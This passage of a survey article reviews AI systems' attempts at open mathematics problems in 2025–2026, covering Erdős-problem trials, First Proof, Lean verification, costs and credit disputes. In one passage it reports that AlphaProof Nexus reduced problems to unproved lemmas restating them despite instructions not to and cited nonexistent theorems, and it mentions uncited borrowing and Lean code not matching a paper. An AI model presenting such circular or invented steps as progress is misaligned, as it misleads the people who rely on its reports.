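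That leaves 13 answers that were correct and addressed the intended question, which are the 13 solutions Clark cites. Eight of them were already in the literature. Aletheia found the published solution in five cases, including problem 333, so Google DeepMind's team already knew about the old solution when Barreto announced his on Christmas morning. In the other three cases, Aletheia wrote its own argument, and people later found a solution in print. These three included problem 397, from the Chinese olympiad test, and problem 1089, which a 1981 paper had answered in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question.

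Feng and colleagues searched the record of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it had copied these three solutions. But they warn that a model can reproduce something from its training data without identifying the source, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

Only five solutions seemed to be new. The team had counted nine before its final literature search, which took longer than any other step. The abstract of *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of open questions solved autonomously as four. Any such count is an upper limit, since someone may still find an earlier solution.

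Five out of 700 is a success rate of 0.7%, and all five are minor results. Aletheia fully solved problems 652 and 1051 and answered one part each of problems 654, 935 and 1040. The answer to 652 follows immediately from a known theorem. The team judged that none of the five would justify a research paper by itself and that the right expert could have solved any of them easily.

Problem 654 shows the typical level of difficulty. The question is whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed half of the points on the vertical axis, at heights such as 3¹⁰ and −3¹⁰, and half on the horizontal axis, at positions such as 2¹⁰ and −2¹⁰. A point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2¹⁰ and −2¹⁰, so it has only n/4 different distances to the n/2 horizontal points. The same is true with the axes swapped,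 so no point has more than 3n/4 different distances, and the answer is no. No four of the points lie on a circle, because that would require a power of 3 to equal a power of 2, which is impossible here.

This answers the question as the website worded it. But elsewhere Erdős had also required that no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong.

### Problem 1051

Feng and colleagues single out problem 1051 as "slightly non-trivial" and of mild interest to other mathematicians. Erdős and Graham posed it in 1980. It is about sums of the form

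- 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

where a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are increasing whole numbers. They must grow so fast that, from some point on, aₙ is at least c^(2ⁿ) for a fixed c greater than 1. The question is whether the sum must be irrational, meaning that it can't equal a fraction p/q of two whole numbers.

The simplest example is aₙ = 2^(2ⁿ), which gives 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. The sum is 1/64 + 1/4,096 + 1/16,777,216 + …. In binary, it has 1s in the 6th, 12th, 24th, 48th, … places after the point and 0s everywhere else. The binary digits of a fraction eventually repeat, but these can't because the gaps between the 1s keep growing, so the sum is irrational. Other sequences don't produce such a regular pattern, so the general proof has to work differently.

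Aletheia's proof assumes that the sum equals p/q and looks for a contradiction. Let Pₙ be the product of the first n numbers in the sequence, and let Rₙ be what remains of the sum after we remove its first n − 1 terms. Multiplying by qPₙ cancels the denominators of p/q and of every term we removed, so qPₙRₙ must be a whole number. It is also positive, so:

- qPₙRₙ ≥ 1

In the example, P₃ is 4 × 16 × 256 = 2¹⁴ and R₃ is about 1/2²⁴, so q must be at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024. At the next step, P₄ is 2³⁰ and R₄ is about 1/2⁴⁸, so q must be at least 2¹⁸, or 262,144. The requirement keeps rising, so no fixed q can satisfy it.

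The same argument works for any sequence that grows steadily, but a sudden jump could make Pₙ unusually large and prevent the contradiction. The middle of the proof rules this out by showing that if the sum were p/q, then aₙ₊₁ would be at most 1.5qPₙ once we drop a few early terms. This forces aₙ to grow roughly like L^(2ⁿ) for some fixed L greater than 1. Pₙ then grows roughly like L^(2·2ⁿ), while Rₙ shrinks like 1/L^(3·2ⁿ). Their product tends to zero, so qPₙRₙ can't always be at least 1.

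Looking at the tail of a sum is a classical idea, and earlier papers had settled closely related questions, but the team could not identify a human argument that Aletheia had obviously followed. Aletheia's original output contained one small mistake, a strict inequality that should have allowed equality. Barreto later wrote a version of the proof in Lean.

People used Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think to generalise the solution, which produced a research paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how a system of the same name turned this paper into 8,513 lines of Lean. Aristotle had failed to do so after tens of hours.

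### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's next large trial required every proof to be in Lean, so nobody had to read wrong proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems then in a public collection. It solved nine, or 2.5%.

The system starts with a Lean file that has "sorry" where the proof should be. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro try to replace it with a proof, using Lean's error messages to correct their attempts. They can pass smaller gaps to AlphaProof. A shared pool stores partial proofs, but Lean can't rate these because it only checks whether a proof is complete. A cheaper model therefore compares them in pairs and rates them from the results, much as chess players are rated from their games. The team stopped work on a problem if the system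 had found no proof after 3,000 rounds.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from only seven problems, because the collection lists some parts and variants separately. They count four of the seven as unambiguously solved. One of the doubtful cases is problem 741, which is about the *density* of certain sets, roughly the share of all whole numbers they contain. As we count further, this share may settle to an exact density or keep fluctuating. If it fluctuates, mathematicians use the upper or lower density, the highest or lowest level the share keeps returning to. For the first part of problem 741, AlphaProof Nexus showed that the answer is no for exact density and yes for upper density. Adamczewski and Bloom list the question for lower density as open.

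The failed attempts included arguments that might have misled a reader in prose, but Lean accepted none of them. The system often reduced a problem to one unproved lemma that merely restated it, even after the team told it not to. It also relied on supposedly established theorems that did not exist.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the computing cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. Their detailed cost figures leave out failed attempts, as does the comparison with another system in *h1* (2026), which follows their method. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or almost $12,000 for each statement solved. The true figure may be higher, because the failed attempts ran for all 3,000 rounds.

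The team also tried the system on 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of whole-number sequences, which Gemini had translated into Lean. The system proved 44 of them, or 9%, after people had excluded faulty translations and results that were already known. Adamczewski and Bloom consider the mathematical significance of these conjectures uncertain.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Most of the problems solved in these trials had received little attention. For FrontierMath Erdős, however, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that mathematicians care about from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He included a conjecture only if a person's solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours, and had to submit a Lean proof. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. An early version of OpenAI's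 GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%.

One was problem 126, which is about how many different primes must appear when we add every pair of numbers in a set and factorise the sums. For the set {1, 3, 5}, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, so the only primes are 2 and 3. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that a set of n numbers always produces at least about log n primes. Erdős later asked whether the minimum grows faster than that. GPT-6 Astra proved that the minimum is at least a fixed multiple of √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000.

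The other was problem 74, about networks that are nearly two-colourable. Suppose we can make any n points of a network two-colourable by deleting at most f(n) links, where f(n) grows with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grew. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are always enough if f(n) grows slowly enough.

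The official run used provisional prices that were about half the real ones, so GPT-6 Astra could spend up to $572 on a conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less, which excluded the model's $405 disproof of problem 1.

They then made more attempts with larger budgets and different settings. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. It failed in all 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures. The model could therefore solve two conjectures almost every time and a few others occasionally, but its chance on most of the rest was probably very low, so the 3% rate shouldn't be read as its chance of solving any given conjecture.

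At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that this may be modest for an important open problem. With the extra attempts included, they spent more than $220,000 on five solutions, or about $44,000 each.

These results probably understate GPT-6 Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) compares the ordinary 18-page solution to the unit distance problem with its Lean version, which has 1.2 million lines. The Lean version is so much longer mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the ordinary version could cite.

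Epoch AI concluded on 1 September that breakthroughs of this kind were "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, its list of solved conjectures had grown to 17 of the 68. Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The list includes solutions from anyone by any method, so it doesn't show how often a model with a fixed budget would succeed.

### First Proof

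The mathematicians who contributed the problems in First Proof already had unpublished proofs, so the problems are not open in the usual sense. The organisers released the first ten on 5 February 2026 and published the solutions just over a week later. *First Proof Second Batch* calls this round an informal experiment. The organisers set no rules for using AI on the problems and did not grade the answers.

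Google DeepMind therefore graded Aletheia's answers itself, with help from outside mathematicians. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems. They ran two versions of it and chose the better answer to each problem. One version alone solved four problems and the other solved five. Neither version gave an answer to the four unsolved problems.

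At least two mathematicians judged whether the answers to each problem would be publishable after minor revisions. They disagreed only on problem 8, where five out of seven accepted the proof. The dispute was about whether some sketchy steps needed more detail, and nobody claimed to have found an error.

The organisers made the second round stricter. They ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees assessed 39 submissions without knowing their source. Two or three referees read each submission. Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. The agent ProofCouncil solved six. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the referees rejected two of its other answers and asked for major revisions to a third, and technical faults kept it from submitting an answer to the remaining problem.

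In the third round, whose solutions appeared on 14 October 2026, five systems each had one attempt of up to 24 hours. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege (based on Claude Opus 5.5) three, and the open-weight system Humanize none. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. Siege declined to answer five problems and received zero for each, while a bad answer could receive a negative score.

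ProofCouncil's improvement from six to nine may partly reflect rapid progress, but each round used new questions and different rules, so easier questions could also explain part of it.

### Why we can't rank the trials by success rate

| Trial | Problems attempted | Solved | Computing cost or limit | Checking by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 open Erdős problems | 13, of which 5 seemed new | One week's run | Mathematicians sorted 212 answers and examined 27 closely |
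| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 353 Lean statements | 9 | A few hundred dollars per problem | Experts checked the meaning of each solved statement |
| FrontierMath Erdős, official run, 2026 | 68 important conjectures | 2, both by GPT-6 Astra | $300 or 72 hours per attempt | Bloom chose the conjectures and reviewed 18 new Lean statements |
| First Proof, first round, February 2026 | 10 questions with unpublished proofs | 6 by Aletheia, best of two versions | No common limit | At least two mathematicians per problem |
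| First Proof, second round, 2026 | 10 new questions | 7 by at least one system | — | Thirty referees for 39 submissions |
| First Proof, third round, October 2026 | 10 new questions | 0 to 9, depending on the system | One attempt of up to 24 hours | Two or three referees per submission |

GPT-6 Astra's 3% success rate on FrontierMath Erdős is only slightly higher than AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5%, but the problems were not equally hard. Problem 138, which appears in both trials, shows how large the difference in difficulty can be. It is about the van der Waerden numbers. W(k) is the smallest number N such that, however we colour the whole numbers from 1 to N with two colours, some k equally spaced numbers have the same colour. For example, W(3) is 9.

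AlphaProof Nexus proved that the difference between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The version in FrontierMath Erdős requires a proof that W(k) eventually outgrows 2ᵏ, 10ᵏ and every other exponential. The first statement is much weaker. For example, the differences between consecutive squares (3, 5, 7 and so on) also grow without limit, but 2ᵏ soon overtakes the squares themselves. The easier version counts toward AlphaProof Nexus's success rate, while the harder one was among the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve.

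The trials also had different standards of novelty. Aletheia's total of 13 includes published solutions that it found by searching. The agent in FrontierMath Erdős could not have done this, because it had no internet access and Bloom had chosen problems with no known solution. In First Proof, a perfect score would add no new theorems, although the proofs could be new. OpenAI later reported that it had solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, but the significance of that 9% depends on which problems it had attempted.

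A success rate is easier to interpret when the problems are chosen at random. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests language models on a random sample from OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures made by mathematicians. A rate from such a sample can at least be generalized to the rest of the collection, unlike a rate from problems chosen for their importance or because they were already in Lean.

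### When checking costs more than solving

Solutions that are cheap to generate can still be expensive if people have to check many wrong answers to find them. Suppose Aletheia's computing had cost $10 for each of the 700 problems, or $7,000 in total. Suppose mathematicians also needed two hours to judge each of the 212 answers, and another 20 hours for each of the 27 they examined closely. At $75 an hour, their 964 hours of work (424 + 540) would cost $72,300.

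With these invented but plausible figures, each of the five new solutions would cost $1,400 in computing and $14,460 in checking. Free computing would reduce the total by only 9%. A verifier that rejected all 137 wrong answers would save more, at least 274 hours, but people would still spend most of the remaining time working out what the problems meant and whether the solutions were new. Feng and colleagues say that people who claim AI is speeding up science often ignore such costs, because they count only the tasks that AI completed faster than a person would have.

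The search was still useful, because nobody knew in advance which of the 700 problems were easy. A mathematician who spent one eight-hour day on each would need 5,600 hours and would probably solve few of them. An expert who knew which five to try might well have been faster than Aletheia and its graders. Aletheia's main contribution was to find problems that had stayed open because few people had looked at them.

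Because Lean checks the proofs, nobody needs to read the failed ones, and a statement reviewed once can be reused for every later model. FrontierMath Erdős took 50 of its 68 statements from an existing collection, so Bloom had only 18 new ones to compare with the original problems. Choosing famous problems also reduces the risk of overlooking an existing solution, because specialists have followed them for decades. But people still have to understand the successful proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom say this will take some time for problem 571, which Bloom considers the hardest of the five that GPT-6 Astra solved.

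To do research without people directing them, AI systems also need to recognise their own mistakes. In December, fewer than a third of the gradable answers that Aletheia's verifier passed were even technically correct. In the first round of First Proof two months later, two updated versions of Aletheia submitted 12 answers, of which Feng and colleagues judged nine correct. The First Proof questions were less ambiguous than the Erdős problems, which probably helped, but the team also credits improvements to the model and the harness. Such progress reduces the work of checking even if the number of solved problems stays the same.

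## The large results of May to November 2026

In May 2026 an AI system solved a famous Erdős problem. By the end of November, OpenAI and an Anthropic employee had between them announced full or partial solutions to three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. These results differ greatly in how thoroughly anyone has checked them and how much people contributed to them.

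### The unit distance problem on a grid

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and OpenAI notes that a square grid gives about 2n. For example, a three-by-three grid has 9 points and 12 pairs, six horizontal and six vertical.

In a larger grid we can get more pairs by counting those at a longer distance and then shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit. A knight's move in chess covers a distance of √5, because 2² + 1² = 5. A point far from the edge has eight neighbours at this distance but only four at distance 1. It has 16 neighbours at distance √65, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². The table shows how many pairs each distance gives.

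| Grid | Points | Pairs at distance 1 | Pairs at distance √5 | Pairs at distance √65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 40 | 48 | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 180 | 288 | 144 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 19,800 | 38,808 | 72,144 |

Longer distances give few pairs in small grids because most of the neighbours lie outside the grid. As the grid grows, it has room for distances that give each point more neighbours. Erdős used this to show that the number of pairs can reach n^(1+c/log log n) for some constant c, so the average number of neighbours keeps growing, but very slowly. He conjectured that the maximum stays below n raised to any fixed exponent above 1, such as n^1.001, once n is large enough. He offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

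### How number fields gave a counterexample

The good distances come from prime numbers. If we write the point (a, b) as a + bi, where i² = −1, the grid becomes a number system called the Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes can be factorised in this system. For example, 5 is (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 is (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). We get a number at distance √65 from zero by multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13:

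- (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
- (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices. But the next ones are 17, 29 and 37, so the distance grows quickly and we need a much larger grid, which is why Erdős's construction gains so little.

OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. A *number field* is a system we get by adding roots, such as √2 or i, to the ordinary fractions. In the Gaussian integers, 17 has one pair of prime factors, 4 + i and 4 − i. If we also allow √2, it has two pairs, and each pair offers a separate choice. For any number f, there is a larger field in which a single prime has f pairs.

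Each number in such a field has f complex coordinates. If the field contains √2, for example, replacing √2 with −√2 wherever it appears gives a second coordinate. The proof uses fields in which a number of length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. It takes the numbers with a fixed denominator whose coordinates all lie within a certain radius. Adding a number of length 1 moves each coordinate by one unit, so the result often lies within the radius too. We then plot only one coordinate of each number in the plane, where any two numbers that differ by a number of length 1 are one unit apart.

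The conjecture is false if the construction gives at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ pairs, where A and B are constants and B is larger than A. For example, if A were 100 and B were 110, n points would have at least n^1.02 pairs, however large f became.

This count could fail because some combinations of prime factors don't correspond to any actual number, and because the numbers may be too thinly spread for enough of them to lie within the radius. The proof controls both problems by using a sequence of ever larger fields whose *discriminants*, which measure this spread, don't grow too fast. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that such sequences exist. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the only prime that needs to split into pairs is 101.

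### Checking and reusing the proof

OpenAI found the proof while testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Sawhney and Sellke verified its answer. The result is autonomous because the model generated the mathematics in one attempt. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the explanation.

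Sawhney and Sellke asked Litt to check the proof, and he soon became convinced it was correct. Litt and eight other mathematicians, including Alon, Bloom, Gowers and Sawin, then published a simpler version. The original used several primes, and Sawin noticed that one was enough. The simplified proof gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014 by sharpening every step. The factor n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is more than 10²¹, so the theorem describes growth for very large n rather than any arrangement we could draw.

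Sawin also tried the method on two related questions, unit distances in three dimensions and the smallest possible number of different distances among n points, but found serious obstacles in both. Liu reports that, days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

The nine mathematicians agreed that the result was important but disagreed about how hard it had been to find. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with their expertise, if asked to look for a counterexample, would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for one, but tried only fields of limited size because letting the size grow was "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Sawin explains that every fixed field gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there was no sign that larger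 fields would help.

Wood's estimate is plausible, but it assumes that someone had already made several unpopular decisions. Bloom lists working seriously on the problem, trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős often said was true, and committing to using number fields, which also required knowing enough about them. The model made these decisions without help. Arul Shankar, who read its recorded reasoning, noted that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. Wood also warns that one success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

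### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²). A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches or shrinks areas near each point. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes the first. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the original.

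In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with Claude Fable 5. Liu describes it as a map of degree 7 in three complex variables. It sends some different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. If we add variables that the map leaves unchanged, we get a counterexample in every higher dimension.

This problem has a very large generator–verifier gap. To check the answer, we only need to calculate one determinant and apply the map to two points. Others verified it within a day in Isabelle, a proof-checking program similar to Lean, and Tao published an explanation. The result's importance is more doubtful than its correctness, because experts care mostly about the two-variable case, which is still open.

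### Navier–Stokes and the outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity of a fluid changes. The Millennium problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Blow-up also occurs in a much simpler equation. If y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², then y = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and has no value at t = 1. The motion of a fluid can reinforce itself in a similar way, but viscosity counteracts this.

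On 8 September, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved the problem by finding a flow that blows up. Smithsonian magazine (2026) describes the flow as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. The abstract of OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that the fluid starts from rest. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the solution needs an outside force. Liu objects that this "is not the unforced Millennium Problem".

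The official problem does allow a force, however. Charles Fefferman's description for the Clay Institute lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them. Two say that smooth flows never break down when there is no outside force. The other two say that a breakdown can happen, and they allow a smooth force. OpenAI's theorem is of the second kind, so if it is correct, it answers the official question. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treats it as a solution. The unforced question is still of great interest, because any breakdown would have to come from the fluid's own motion.

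On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without a force. It came with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote about it that month, nobody had independently checked it, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released the numerical part.

### What did Lean verify?

OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper and about 230,000 lines of Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's public prices that this cost $6–10 million. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who worked on the AlphaEvolve study, said that the code compiled and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. But he also said the paper "doesn't teach us much", because it doesn't separate the important parts from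 the routine ones.

In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code and the paper don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

If Hansen is right, the theorem is probably still true, since a formal proof of the right statement is enough to establish it. But the Lean code then doesn't show that the argument in the paper is correct, and since that is the only version people can try to read, someone still has to check it by hand.

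### Who deserves the credit?

Buckmaster and Alpöge were already working on Navier–Stokes before OpenAI, using AI tools that included OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI says it started its own effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. He also says OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

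OpenAI denies using the pair's work. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before its release. But it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Bubeck said OpenAI's model had used totally different means for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Scientific American found that the two methods were similar for Navier–Stokes.

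The similarity doesn't prove copying, because specialists had expected this problem to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. But even OpenAI's account weakens the case for autonomy a little, because the rumours suggested that the problem could now be solved, which is useful to know before spending millions of dollars on it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the practical worry of whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools for unpublished work.

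Earlier results had drawn complaints too. In August OpenAI released its Astra model's solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Wood had made the same criticism of the unit distance proof. She writes that a person who leaves out such references may not have known the earlier work, but a language model is in some sense familiar with all of it.

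### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model and listed no human authors. The manuscripts covered the 372 problems the model had solved out of about 4,000. People posed the problems, and OpenAI did not say which ones its agents had failed to solve. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models.

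Machine-checkable code accompanied 127 of the 372 solutions, or about a third. OpenAI published its agents' reasoning for only ten. Liu reports that within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. Together these are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors could be much higher, because many of the papers are over 100 pages long and few people could have read them in that time. OSVerify, a checking agent that Liu helped build, found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints in one comparison. Eleven papers are too few to estimate an error rate, and some of the mistakes may be easy to fix.

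Some of the claimed theorems would be major results. One is that a Kakeya set in four-dimensional Euclidean space, defined with unit line segments instead of whole lines, must have full dimension even though it can have zero volume. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed the same result for every number of dimensions. It also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem, and released both arguments for experts to study.

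OpenAI announced a third result that day, on another Millennium problem. It says its model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, has a sound mathematical basis. The full problem also asks for proof of a "mass gap". OpenAI has not published the 1,147-page argument, because a committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that it is correct.

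### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. For s > 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2.

This determines how evenly the primes are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes below x has a limit that grows only slightly faster than √x, and at a million that limit is about 550. We can find the error at a million by counting the primes, but only a proof can establish such a limit for every x.

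On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. In his account, summarised in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he directed the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. One central idea was to carry over methods from the Weil conjectures, which are related statements, proved in the twentieth century, about equations over finite number systems. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a larger family of functions.

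He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short note. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, Lean's main library, certified the statement and the proof of the classical hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had reviewed. The volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and the Comparator tool and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

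Dozens of volunteers compiled the code and got the same raw proof. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted it. Two of these have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, which reduces the risk that an undiscovered flaw in Lean let an error through. The volunteers also checked a copy of the proof that contained no active code, so that nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere.

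This is stronger evidence than exists for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, because the certified proof is the one Alpöge released and there is no separate paper that might differ from it. But people have very little to read, and by December no journal had published a complete account for human readers. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" but noted that nobody yet fully understood the proof.

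As of December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that its rules were written "in a pre-AI era" and that any award must wait until formal verification is complete, according to International Business Times Australia. Bridson also called the announcement historically significant, and the institute has not claimed that there is an error.

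### Forecasts that events overtook

In July 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon. He answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). Alpöge announced his proof 16 months later. Litt's caution was reasonable, since contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem while research takes months or years, and he listed obstacles such as long-term planning. But he also wrote that some or all of these obstacles might soon be solved, and that forecast proved more accurate.

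Litt changed his mind well before the Riemann proof. In February 2026 he wrote that he expected to lose a bet he had made the year before, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers comparable to the best of 2025 at a similar cost to human experts. In May he wrote in the paper by Alon and colleagues that AI had so far had minimal impact on his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, but that he did not expect this to last long. Claude and Alpöge adapted methods from work on the Weil conjectures, which belong to that field.

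Bloom had also expected slower progress. On 16 April he put the unit distance problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were easy. He thought AI would eventually make progress on at least a couple of the ten, but he did not expect it to happen a month later.

The unit distance result of 20 May contradicted the claim that AI could solve only problems that experts had neglected. Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. A narrower claim, that AI could not find proofs that needed major new ideas, lasted longer. Gowers at first thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

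The Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results were also constructions, so they did not contradict this view. The Riemann proof does, because it establishes a general statement about infinitely many zeros. But Alpöge helped choose the approach, so the proof is the joint work of an expert and an AI system rather than an autonomous result. OpenAI's October manuscripts may contain autonomous proofs of comparable difficulty, but those without Lean code need more checking before we can rely on them. Gowers bet in May that progress was not about to level off and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected, and he was right within six months.

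Whether AI can produce deep new ideas is harder to judge, because experts have not yet worked out which parts of the Riemann proof are new. The larger results also add little to the unit distance proof as evidence about autonomy. Litt observed in May that the best autonomous AI mathematics came from working through lists of problems, while human mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply. The questions behind the later results also all came from people, and the Riemann question was 167 years old.

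## How minor and major results are told apart

A problem's age is a poor measure of its difficulty, but news reports about AI mathematics nearly always give it because it is easy to look up and seems to indicate difficulty. In 2026, AI systems solved the unit distance problem, which was 80 years old, and Erdős problem 728, which was about 50. Specialists had worked hard on the unit distance problem, but hardly anyone had looked at problem 728.

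Old problems are also common. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, searched 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 for disclosed use of AI. In the papers where AI had done substantive mathematical work, they found 717 entries for named open problems, 510 of which the papers reported as fully solved. Jin and colleagues did not check the proofs. Only 329 entries had a date for the problem, and 92 of those dates were before 2000. If age alone made a result major, AI would probably have helped produce dozens of major results in under six months.

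### What makes a result important?

The hours of serious work spent on a question would be a better measure of its difficulty than the years it has been open. A question that a hundred specialists each spend a month on has received more than eight years of work, while one posed in an old paper may have received none in fifty years. But mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts, so the hours are hard to count.

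A few failed attempts by experts can also give a misleading impression of how hard a problem is. In 2019 Will Brian and Paul Larson posed a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. According to Human Progress' *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, they could not solve it then or in several later attempts. Barreto and Price, who had worked on problem 728, got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4 could each solve it at least some of the time, so it was not hard for the AI systems of early 2026.

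Many mathematicians care more about whether a solution contains a new method. Bloom discusses this in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which accompanies a collection of unsolved problems he helped choose. He compares mathematical knowledge to a spiky shape with many gaps between the spikes. In July 2026 he wrote that AI had been very good at filling these gaps with existing ideas, often in unexpected ways, but asked whether it could extend the shape outwards.

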